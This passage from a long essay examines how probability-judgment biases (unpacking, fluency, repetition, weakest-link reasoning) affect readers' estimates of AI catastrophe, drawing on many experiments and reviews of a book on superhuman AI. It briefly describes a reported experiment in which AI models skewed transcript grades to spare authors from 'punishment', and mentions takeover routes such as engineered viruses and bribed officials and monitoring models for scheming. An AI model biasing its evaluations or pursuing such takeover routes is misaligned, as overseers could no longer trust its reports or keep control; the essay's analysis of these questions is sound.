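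Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern: typical examples had no effect on estimates, and atypical ones lowered them. They attribute this to people interpreting a category narrowly. "A disease" makes people think of a few typical diseases. "Pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" makes them think mostly of the three named, and "any other disease" does little to remind them of the more typical ones. The examples replace what people would have thought of, whereas support theory assumes that they add to it.

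*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, reports that in the 2004 experiments an atypical example could also raise the estimate, if people found it more likely than the examples it replaced. The paper's own four experiments, with 1,115 participants, held typicality steady and varied how similar the examples were to each other. People gave higher probabilities to an Italian businessman visiting "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to one visiting "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Three eastern capitals seem to keep people's attention on one part of Europe.

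People may also average the probabilities of alternatives when they should add them. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski describe other researchers' experiment with Linda, in which people found it more plausible that she was a journalist than that she was "a journalist or a realtor". This is the reverse of the error with the feminist bank teller. Averaging could contribute to this error too, because an unlikely alternative lowers the average.

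### Lists of small probabilities

In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) found that an outcome seemed less likely to people who had learned the probability of every route to it. They named this the Unlikelihood Effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the data and ran six new experiments.

In the main scenario, everyone has a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. One group read that a single species of flea accounted for the whole 58%, while the other read about seven species that each accounted for roughly 8%. Both groups then marked on a slider how likely people were to get the infection. The group that read about seven species gave lower ratings on average, even though the total probability was the same.

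Most people in that group answered close to 58%, but a minority gave very low answers that pulled the average down. Ingendahl and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings and found that some had averaged the seven numbers, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. Only 61% of the people who saw the list mentioned the 58% in their explanation, compared with 84% of the others. The effect disappeared among those who mentioned it.

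Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that small numbers make people think of reasons why the outcome is unlikely. That may be part of the explanation, but when they asked participants in one experiment to list their thoughts, 77% listed no such reasons. Confusion about the arithmetic seems to matter more in the flea scenario. In a repeat of that scenario, the gap between the groups was 0.70 standard deviations. It shrank to 0.23 in a version with a pie chart, and disappeared when people first practiced on a similar problem about the makes of car in a town.

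The effect was harder to remove when people given the list had to work out the total themselves. In a scenario about vitamin deficiency, one group read that a shortage harmed the immune system in 96% of people by affecting one protein. The other group read about 21 proteins, with probabilities between 2% and 8%, and wasn't given the total. The gap between the groups was 1.39 standard deviations, and a pie chart reduced it only to 0.87. Part of the gap remained even when there were only two routes, with probabilities of 46% and 40%, and people had practiced adding.

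Readers have no agreed total probability of AI catastrophe to check their estimates against. A reader who sees six separate routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, may conclude that the total risk is about 1%. If no two of the routes can happen together, the total is 6%.

### How the findings fit together

Participants in the experiments on detailed stories answered a different question from those in the experiments on mechanisms. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters estimated how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland *and* that the superpowers would then suspend relations. Stephan and colleagues' participants took the cause as given and judged whether the effect would follow. The same person could make both errors. They might rate an invasion followed by a diplomatic break as more likely than a diplomatic break for any reason. They might then become less confident that an invasion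 would lead to a break after learning that it would do so through the expulsion of ambassadors.

This suggests one reason a catastrophe argument can affect people so differently. Someone who reads it as a single story judges how coherent it seems overall, and a believable cause makes it seem more coherent, while someone who sees a series of steps is more likely to ask whether each would really lead to the next. A numbered list of premises probably encourages people to check each step, although these experiments did not compare a list with a story.

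The effect also depends a lot on the kind of detail added. The extra conditions on the Stanford doctors' longer list, like the most effective motives in the crime problems, were plausible, and some of the doctors had probably overlooked them. But Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that spelling out details everyone already has in mind can make an event seem less likely. The event then seems less simple, and people take that as evidence against it. New but far-fetched details can also lower estimates, as horses did in Sarah's case.

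How new items should affect a reader's probability estimate depends on whether they are steps that must all happen or alternative routes to the same outcome. An item that the general description already covered should not change the estimate unless the reader had overlooked it.

Arguments about AI catastrophe combine steps that must all happen with alternative ways each step could happen. Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise is one of several steps that must all happen, but AI systems could disempower humanity in many ways. Suppose an author writes that such systems could use engineered viruses, cyberattacks and bribed officials. A reader who takes this as a plan that needs all three will give the step a much lower probability than one who takes it as three separate options.

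### The exotic weapon

None of these studies tested arguments about AI, so applying them to one is an inference from judgments about diseases, pets and flea bites.

Suppose an author claims that a superhuman AI could kill everyone, for example by designing self-replicating machines too small to see. The author means this as one possible method among many. The claim is true if any method would work, so naming one cannot make the claim less probable.

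Without the example, readers might have thought of a pandemic or a nuclear war. If Sloman and colleagues are right about narrow interpretation, many will now think of tiny machines instead. Those who find the machines absurd will tend to find the claim absurd too, and may believe they have refuted it. Adding "or by some other means" may not help much, because the questions about diseases and pets contained a similar phrase. Moving the example out of the sentence that readers have to judge might help, since horses had no effect when they appeared only in a list beforehand.

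For some readers, the example could make the outcome seem more likely. A person who can't imagine how software could physically harm anyone has very little reason to believe the claim, and even an odd method may give them some. Someone who knows the relevant science and takes such machines seriously may find them more convincing than a pandemic, which would probably leave survivors.

It is sometimes reasonable to lower one's estimate after reading the example. Readers reasonably expect authors to choose a strong example, so one that seems physically impossible is some evidence that the author has not thought carefully about methods, or that good methods are scarce. The strength of that evidence depends on why the author chose the example. An author may pick an exotic weapon to show how far an AI's abilities could exceed our own, or to avoid publishing usable instructions for a more ordinary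 weapon.

A skeptic can check whether the example is swaying their estimate too much by setting it aside and estimating the chance that *no* method would succeed. Following Redelmeier and colleagues' advice, they should consider how people could detect and stop an attack as thoroughly as they consider the attacks themselves. Otherwise they are weighing a vivid list of weapons against a vague hope that someone would intervene.

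An author could also replace the one strange weapon with several methods of different kinds. Going by the experiments on European cities, that would probably raise readers' estimates, but it might raise them too far. In a pilot study by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, participants gave higher probabilities on average to descriptions with varied examples than to descriptions with no examples, although both covered the same events.

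## Ease of reading and ease of imagining

Examples affect people's estimates by changing what comes to mind, and how easily it comes to mind can also matter. Psychologists use the word "fluency" for how easily a person reads a statement, understands it or pictures what it describes. Fluency depends on the reader as well as the text, so a page of organic chemistry may be easy for a chemist and very hard for a non-chemist to read.

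Familiarity, vividness and coherence are distinct, but all three tend to increase fluency. Something is familiar if the reader has met it before, vivid if it is rich in sensory or emotional detail, and coherent if its parts fit together. An insurance contract can be coherent but hard to read, and a dream can be vivid but make no sense. Larger type makes a sentence easier to read without making it more familiar, vivid or coherent.

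### Why ease can feel like truth

Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, review several decades of experiments on fluency. They argue that people notice how easy something feels more readily than why it feels easy, so they often treat the ease as information about whatever they are judging. In one experiment, people thought they had seen a new item before because it was easy to perceive.

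When people judge whether a claim is true, they may consider whether it is consistent and agrees with what they know, whether the source is credible, whether others believe it and how much evidence supports it. Claims that do well on these tests are usually easier to process. For instance, people take longer to read a claim that conflicts with their beliefs. Ease of processing is therefore a real but unreliable sign of truth, and it misleads people when it comes from something irrelevant, such as a clear typeface.

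People judge likelihood in a similar way. An event seems more likely the more easily a person can recall or imagine it, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. This often works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. Someone who easily remembers three burglaries on their street has good reason to worry about a fourth, but watching a lot of crime dramas can make burglary easy to picture without making it any more likely.

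When people struggle to think of examples, the difficulty can influence them more than the examples do. Schwarz (2005) reports in *When Thinking Feels Difficult* that people who recalled many of their own risky behaviors thought they were at lower risk than people who recalled only a few. Recalling many is hard, and people seem to have taken that difficulty as a sign that they couldn't be taking many risks. This may also be why the consumers studied by Biswas and colleagues became less worried about a product after imagining a longer list of reasons it might fail.

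### Repetition

Repetition is the best-studied source of fluency. In a typical experiment, people read trivia statements that they are unlikely to know are true or false, and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. A typical repeated statement would get a higher rating than roughly 64% of new ones.

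Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analyzed ratings from 567 people and found the effect immediately after the first reading, as well as a day, a week and a month later. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14, so people were still nearly undecided about the repeated ones.

Fluency may not be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues discuss another theory, in which repeating a statement strengthens the links between its concepts in memory, so the statement seems more coherent. Both theories can explain why a paraphrase works about as well as an exact repetition.

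*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most of these studies use trivia. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the average effect for headlines was only 0.17. Some experiments found no reliable effect for highly implausible statements, but *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites two studies that did find one.

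Someone who has often heard that AI could cause human extinction may find the claim more believable than someone hearing it for the first time, even if neither knows of any evidence for it. Repeatedly hearing that AI is just another tool should make that claim more believable too. Repetition may help a multi-step argument less, because repeating one step, such as "misaligned systems will seek power", might do little for a reader who doubts that anyone will build such systems.

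### Legible and illegible type

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether ease of reading affects judgments of truth when statements are not repeated. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true more often. The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

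The effect of visual legibility on belief may be even smaller. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments on color contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more inclined to believe them. Combining these results with those of published studies made the effect look less robust than psychologists had thought. A report on AI risk probably can't gain much credibility from good typography.

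If ease makes people accept things too readily, difficulty might make them more careful. A well-known 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues seemed to show this. Forty Princeton students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a normal font got 1.90 right on average, while those given a hard-to-read font got 2.45.

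*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,300 people. The average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. None of the 16 attempts found a significant improvement. The original result came entirely from one problem, which 4 of the 20 students with the normal font and 16 of the 20 with the hard-to-read font solved. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the normal-font group had probably done unusually badly by chance.

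Alter and colleagues later suggested that only people of high ability benefit from a difficult font, since extra thought doesn't help someone who can't solve the problem. But Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale undergraduates or people with high scores on an intelligence test. They found none even among people who solved all three problems once they knew that the tempting answers were wrong. The difficult font slowed people down from about 50 seconds to 53 but did not improve their answers. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, however good people were with numbers.

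The evidence on memory is more mixed. Meyer and colleagues thought that, on balance, difficult fonts did help people remember what they read. But Taylor, Sanson and colleagues found in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* that Sans Forgetica, a font intended to aid memory, does not improve it.

These experiments varied the font rather than the prose, so they don't rule out that a demanding style makes some readers more careful. But they also don't support the idea that a dense, technical account of AI risk will make readers think harder.

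### Imagining an outcome

In several experiments, people who imagined an event came to think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had some students imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people who imagined being arrested for a crime believed more strongly that it could happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

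*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) reports that imagining a disease made people think they were more likely to catch it if it was easy to imagine, but that trying to imagine a disease made them think they were less likely to catch it if it was hard to imagine. People apparently took their own difficulty as a sign that the disease was improbable.

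A later experiment casts some doubt on how general these effects are. *A Terrible Future* (Bø and Wolff, 2019) divided 277 people into four groups. The first imagined sitting in a restaurant on a future vacation abroad and suddenly hearing explosions and shooting. The second imagined that the same thing had happened on a past trip. The third thought about possible terror attacks in general terms, and the fourth did no exercise. All four groups then rated the risk of six kinds of attack abroad, and their ratings did not differ.

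Bø and Wolff registered their hypothesis in advance, which makes the result more credible. But they planned the sample to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one. They also measured perceived risk, which combines how likely an attack seems with how bad it would be. People already know a terror attack would be terrible, and many have seen news footage of one, so the exercise may have added little.

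Imagining can also correct a mistaken estimate. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research in which people judged pandemic risks better after an exercise that paired facts with imagined consequences. The facts may explain the improvement, since a person who only imagines an outcome learns nothing about how often it happens.

### Explaining an outcome

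Explaining how something could happen requires more than picturing it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments and found that people became more confident in a possibility after explaining or imagining it. Koehler's account, which does not depend on fluency, is that people explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they interpret it, in ways that disadvantage the alternatives.

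Someone asked to explain how a company could lose control of an AI system will probably think of commercial pressure and inadequate testing. If asked instead to explain how the company kept control, they would more likely think of regulators and of faults that engineers caught in time. They could have thought of all these considerations from the start, but each task brings only some of them to mind.

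Readers of a scenario don't have to work out the explanation themselves, but to follow it they still have to suppose that its events happen. By Koehler's reasoning, that should be enough to raise their confidence. Schwarz and colleagues also cite jury research to support the idea that people accept a claim more readily when it fits into a broader story.

Considering another outcome can counteract the effect. In the experiments in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), people who explained two possible outcomes gave less biased estimates than people who explained one. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it did not have to be the opposite of the first. Thinking about one alternative seems to prompt people to think of others.

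Adding a second scenario, however, helps only if people lower their estimate for one outcome when they raise it for the other. Tetlock's experts did not do this enough when they considered Canada's future.

### Careful readers and the effort to correct

Repeating a claim makes it more believable, and intelligence and knowledge offer little protection. Ye and colleagues report that the effect holds across levels of cognitive ability and persists even when people have an incentive to be accurate. Hearing several times that the Atlantic is the largest ocean makes the claim more believable even to people who know that the Pacific is larger. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) reports the same effect among people who accept climate science. The effect may even require some familiarity with the subject. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2011)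 cite a study by Arkes and colleagues that found no effect in fields people said they knew little about.

What people do when they first read a statement matters more. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the illusory-truth effect averaged 0.47 standard deviations when people read passively, but only 0.10 when they judged each statement's truth on first reading. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) reports that the effect disappears when people focus on accuracy. The protection may be temporary, since in some studies it faded after about two days. A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

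In studies where people recall examples, those who consider the topic important or want to be accurate rely more on what they recall and less on how easily they recall it. But Schwarz and colleagues point out that ease can still influence careful thinkers indirectly, because people have more confidence in thoughts that came to them easily. A skeptic who quickly thinks of two objections to the argument for AI catastrophe may be too confident in them.

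People can also correct for ease once they notice its source. When they realize that a text is hard to read because of its font, the difficulty stops affecting their judgment. But they also discount the feeling when they are wrong about its source. A reader who distrusts polished arguments might attribute a scenario's plausibility to clever writing when its steps actually fit together well. Another might blame their discomfort on the strange subject when they have actually sensed that one step doesn't follow from the last. Both would have to recheck the steps to find out.

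### Picturing an unfamiliar future

Nobody has seen an AI system take control of a country, and most people can't recall anything much like it. If they try to picture it and fail, they may conclude that it is unlikely, as people did when they struggled to imagine a disease. But difficulty imagining an event is only weak evidence that it is unlikely. In 1900, hardly anyone could have pictured criminals in another country shutting down a hospital's computers, but that didn't indicate how often it would later happen.

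Published AI scenarios often include dates, characters and a sequence of decisions, so someone who could not picture a takeover before can picture one in detail after reading. Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 3%, and a reader's estimate rises from 0.5% to 10% after reading such a scenario. Some increase would be reasonable if the story revealed a possibility they had overlooked. The rest would come from how easy the story was to imagine, and another skilled writer could have produced a similar increase for a different future.

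A story in which engineers find a fault, delay a product for a year and fix it is easy to believe but isn't exciting to read. So when people weigh the disasters they have read about against futures in which nothing terrible happens, they may have fewer detailed pictures of those futures.

No one knows how much any of this affects people's estimates of AI risk. A shift of a third of a standard deviation in ratings of trivia can't be converted into a change in probability, and the experiments on imagining mostly concerned familiar kinds of events. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 10% probably disagree about more than how easily they can picture it.

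## Judging an argument by its weakest step

Many skeptics accept most of the argument for AI catastrophe but object to a single step, and they may then see no reason to consider the rest. They are applying the weakest-link rule, under which an argument is only as strong as its least convincing step.

Suppose an argument's conclusion depends on all five of its steps. A reader gives four of the steps a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, assuming each time that the earlier steps are true. The weakest-link rule gives the conclusion the lowest of these probabilities, 0.5. Multiplying them gives about 0.33, and averaging them gives 0.82. Changing the argument also affects the three results differently.

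| Method | Original five steps | Weak step improved to 0.9 | Sixth step added at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest link) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The probability that every step in an argument is true is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. It can't be higher than the probability of the weakest step, and it equals that probability only if all the other steps are certain. Averaging the probabilities, which is one proposed explanation of the conjunction fallacy, gives a number higher than the weakest step's probability unless all the steps are equally probable.

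The weakest-link rule, which treats a conclusion as being as likely as its weakest step, overestimates the probability of a long argument's conclusion. Carlsmith's lowest figure for any premise is 40%, about eight times the 5% he gets by multiplying all six. But skeptics who talk about weak links usually mean that one unconvincing step is enough reason to reject the argument, and rarely mean to estimate the conclusion's probability this way.

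### Where the rule comes from

Philosophers developed the rule for reasoning from premises that are believable but uncertain. In *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, Walton (1992) discusses Nicholas Rescher's 1976 version, under which a conclusion logically implied by a set of consistent premises is at least as plausible as the least plausible premise. So "A and B" is at least as plausible as the weaker of A and B. Because "A and B" also implies each of them, it can't be more plausible than either, so its plausibility must equal that of the weaker one.

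Several claims together can be less probable than the weakest of them, and Walton doubts that their combined plausibility always equals that of the weakest. Heads on the first toss of a coin is as plausible as heads on the second, but two heads in a row is less plausible than either. Walton also imagines good evidence that someone called Jones is under five feet tall, and good evidence that Jones is an All-Star forward for the Los Angeles Lakers. Each claim might be believable on its own, but hardly anyone would believe both.

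Walton still defends the rule for debates in which one person tries to persuade another who is inclined to resist. If the argument needs all its premises, a sensible opponent attacks the weakest, because successfully questioning it keeps the argument from meeting its burden of proof. This is good advice about where to aim an objection, but a claim can fail to meet a burden of proof and still be probable, as when a jury rightly acquits a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty.

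Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defends a version that also covers inferences, in which an argument justifies its conclusion only as well as its weakest premise or inference. Pollock's main reason is that multiplying probabilities would rule out a lot of ordinary reasoning. If 100 independent premises are each 99% likely, the chance that all are true is only 37%. Yet an engineer building a bridge will readily use 100 measurements to calculate the size of a girder.

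Engineers expect some measurements to be slightly off and choose a girder with strength to spare, so the bridge will stand even if several are wrong. But the catastrophe Carlsmith describes happens only if all six premises are true. Pollock is also explaining when a belief is justified, which is different from how probable it is. Under his rule, an argument with 100 steps at 90% each is as strong as an argument with one such step, although the chance that all 100 steps are true is about 1 in 38,000.

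The weakest-link rule also means that strengthening any step except the weakest does not strengthen the argument. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) includes a condition that an argument should become stronger if its final inference does and nothing else changes. The rule fails this condition whenever a premise is weaker than the final inference.

### How much should one bad step matter?

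A reader who finds a step weak can lower their estimate of the conclusion in proportion. Suppose they thought every step of the five-step argument was 90% likely, then decided that one was only 50% likely. The probability of the conclusion would fall from 59% to 33%.

They might instead reject the whole argument. This is right if the step is false or nearly certain to be false. It is also right if the author claimed to have proved the conclusion, since a proof can't rely on a step that is as likely to be false as true. But a reader who then puts the conclusion's probability near zero has confused "unproven" with "false". In this example, there is still a one-in-three chance that every step is true.

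Or the reader might decide that the author is a poor judge, and trust them less on every other step. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when this is reasonable:

P(careful given bad step) = P(bad step given careful) × P(careful) / P(bad step)

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that an author reasons carefully, then finds that the author has given a poor argument for one of the steps. The reader thinks that 10% of careful authors and 50% of careless ones would include a step argued this badly. The overall probability of such a step is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.18, so the probability that the author is careful falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44%.

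Now suppose the reader hasn't checked the other four steps, and thinks each is 90% likely if the author is careful and 50% likely if not. Lowering only the weak step to 50% would give the conclusion a 27% chance, which is below 33% because the author might have been careless all along. If the weak step also makes the reader trust the author less, the chance falls to 16%.

The result depends mostly on how often a careful author would make the same mistake. If the subject is so difficult that 40% of careful authors would have included the bad step, the probability that this author is careful falls only to 76%, and the probability of the conclusion ends up at 26%. The kind of mistake also matters, since a slip about biochemistry is weak evidence that someone misunderstands the incentives of AI companies. A reader who can check the other steps needs to rely much less on the author's judgment.

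People judge sources by what the sources tell them. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested this with short scenarios. In one, a clinical nurse specialist recommended a remedy for a severe cough. Some participants read that he suggested plenty to drink, and others that he suggested Valium. Participants thought sources less reliable after unexpected claims, such as the Valium recommendation.

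Trusting a source less because it makes an implausible claim is usually sensible, but it puts anyone who has discovered something surprising and true at a disadvantage. In one of the two models that Collins and colleagues consider, any claim that the listener thinks is less than 50% likely reduces the source's credibility. Someone who considers AI catastrophe unlikely would therefore trust an author less as soon as they learned the conclusion, before finding any mistakes in the argument.

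### Weak reasons that hurt a strong case

Brown University (2011) describes five experiments in which its psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that giving people a weak reason to believe a prediction can make them think it less likely than giving them no reason. In one, people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who read about a $250 tax credit for buying such a car gave lower estimates than those who didn't, even though other people who saw only the information about the credit rated it as evidence for the prediction.

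The effect persisted when people could either take $10 for certain or receive $30 if a prediction came true. People were less willing to bet that milk would spoil by a certain date if they had read that the refrigerator lost power for 30 minutes. Fernbach and colleagues think people concentrate on the cause they have just read about and neglect others. Someone who reads nothing about tax credits may think of fuel prices or better batteries instead.

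A weak reason can also make people wonder why the speaker didn't offer a better one. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) explains the effect of faint praise this way. In an experiment reported in an earlier paper, *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), 95 students rated James, an applicant for a mathematics degree. Their ratings fell when his mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met him once a term and wouldn't have known much about his mathematics.

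The students' inference is reasonable if the teacher would probably have mentioned any mathematical ability James had. Harris and colleagues asked the students how likely this was. Four of the 62 students who saw only the weak reference gave answers that implied no faint-praise effect, and none of the four showed one.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the same idea with a game. Two contestants see five sticks that are hidden from a judge, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wants the judge to conclude that the average length is above 5 inches, the other that it is below 5, and each may show the judge one stick. A 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "long" seems to support that side, but if it is the longest of the five, the average is probably below 5.

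The 723 participants first predicted which sticks the contestants would show, and then played the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw weak evidence, their average rating was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favored the contestant. The others averaged 50.1, so the weak evidence hardly moved them. The backfire therefore came from people who had good reason to count weak evidence against the contestant, because they expected the contestant to show anything stronger.

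Weak reasons can also dilute strong ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people listened to a real commercial for an antidepressant. Half heard the full 78-second version, and the others heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full list judged the side effects less severe overall.

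Sivanathan and Kakkar pooled most of the data and estimated the effect at 0.285 standard deviations, which is fairly small. They attribute it to people averaging the severity of the side effects, so that adding dry mouth to a list that includes strokes makes the whole list seem less severe. The effect disappeared when they printed the major side effects in large, bold red type, which supports this explanation.

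Dilution does not always happen. In the experiment about James, praise for his punctuality slightly raised students' ratings of him when it followed strong praise for his mathematics, although averaging the two would have lowered them. The students already knew the most important fact about James, so they had no reason to wonder what had been left out. They also rated him after each piece of praise, which may have encouraged them to treat the second piece as an addition.

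### Separate reasons and connected steps

All of these experiments involve separate reasons for the same conclusion. A drug that can cause a stroke is dangerous whether or not it also causes a dry mouth. Walton and Pollock both treat separate reasons differently from premises that an argument needs all of. When either of two reasons would be enough, the conclusion is at least as strong as the better reason makes it, so adding a weak reason doesn't weaken it.

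If an argument needs every step, adding a doubtful one should lower the probability of its conclusion, so the experiments don't show that skeptics overreact to weak steps in the argument for AI catastrophe. They are more relevant to how an author supports an individual step. Someone who defends "misaligned AI could defeat humanity" with two good reasons and a weak one may persuade fewer readers than someone who gives only the good ones.

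No experiment seems to have given people a chain of argument with one weak step and tested whether they take the minimum, multiply or average. In the marble experiments, the averaging formula predicted people's estimates better than multiplication did. It gave 80% of the weight to the lower number, which makes it close to the weakest-link rule. But those experiments used pairs of random draws, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants of anything.

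In *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, Phillips and Hahn (2025) studied hearsay that passes through two witnesses, one more reliable than the other. Swapping the witnesses changes how much the testimony is worth, but 49% of participants thought the order made no difference, and only 25% chose the better order. Someone who judged the testimony by its less reliable witness would ignore the order, but so would someone who simply multiplied the two reliabilities, and the result doesn't show which method people used.

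Judging an argument one step at a time probably helps. In the studies in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), people assessing trial evidence made errors when they had to combine a lot of it in their heads, such as counting redundant testimony twice or treating contradictory testimony as if it agreed. They didn't make these errors when they judged the fine logical details of the same evidence.

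### Reviewers who stopped at one step

In their popular book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. Some complaints were about the book's tone and fictional scenario, but several reviewers objected to particular steps in the argument.

*Book Review*, a newsletter piece by Changing Lanes, lays out the book's argument as a chain of claims: AI systems will develop their own preferences, those preferences will conflict with human values, the systems will try to eliminate humanity, they will succeed, and humans will be unable to learn by trial and error how to prevent this. The reviewer finds several of the book's arguments strong, but writes that "a chain breaks at its weakest link" and calls the gap in the argument about preferences "fatal".

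Yudkowsky and Soares support this step by comparing a self-driving taxi that follows fixed directions with one that can find its way around any city. They argue that the flexible taxi must in some sense want to reach its destination. The reviewer replies that this taxi may find new routes simply because its design produces those outputs, just as a chess program's design makes it defend its queen.

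Part of this disagreement is about the word "want". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the word to chess programs, because they behave as if they want to win. In that sense, the chess program is an example of wanting rather than a counterexample. But the Changing Lanes reviewer also asks why an AI would protect its goals from modification, and agreement about chess would not answer that question.

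When the newsletter reposted the review, the reviewer added a preface about new evidence from Anthropic. AI models graded transcripts after learning that a negative grade would lead to the "punishment" of the transcript's author, and they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The reviewer took this as some evidence, though not proof, that the models had goals, and changed their view somewhat. The new evidence made this step more likely to be true, even though the book's own argument for it was no better than before.

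Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book's definition of intelligence combines predicting the world with steering it. Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take, but it can't drive the car. The distinction is sound, though it matters less when companies deliberately build systems that act. The review argues that the planning parts of such systems are conventional software that people can understand, but that isn't true of agents in which the language model does the planning.

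The review's last line advises readers to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's judgment because they dismiss alternatives so easily. By Bayes' rule, that is reasonable only to the extent that more careful authors would have been slower to dismiss the same alternatives. Readers can assess the reviewer's other objections, including that some complex systems are impossible to predict accurately, without forming any opinion of Yudkowsky and Soares.

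Kraus reacts more proportionately, identifying three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Before then, for instance, cheap AI models might monitor more capable ones for signs of scheming, and disruptions such as job losses or deepfake scams might alarm the public enough for governments to act. Kraus concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but that skeptics can't yet claim to have won the argument and even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

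Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, defends the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and complains that critics treat flaws in its arguments as though they refuted its title. If someone argues that a bridge is safe because its paint is new, the argument is poor, but the bridge might still be safe. Similarly, a poor argument that AI systems will develop goals doesn't show that they won't.

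Kendiukhov goes too far in claiming that the title would still be true if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong. Kendiukhov's reason is that humanity would have to solve many hard and independent problems at once. But much of what critics dispute is whether the problems are that hard and whether humanity must solve all of them. A reader who believed a step only because of an argument that turns out to be bad should return to the probability they gave the step before reading the argument.

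A bad argument is sometimes a reason to lower confidence in its conclusion even further. Yudkowsky has written about this danger for many years and wants to persuade people, so readers might expect him to give the best available argument, as the students expected James's mathematics teacher to do. If his argument for a step is poor, perhaps there isn't a better one. This inference is weaker for a short popular book, which may leave out more technical arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares published extensive online material to answer objections, and even the reviewer for Reason found it more coherent than the book.

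## When multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer

The weakest-link rule overestimates the probability that a long argument's conclusion is true, and multiplying the steps' probabilities avoids this error. But someone who chooses the probabilities badly can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps. The best-known example is about an election.

### Trump's six stages

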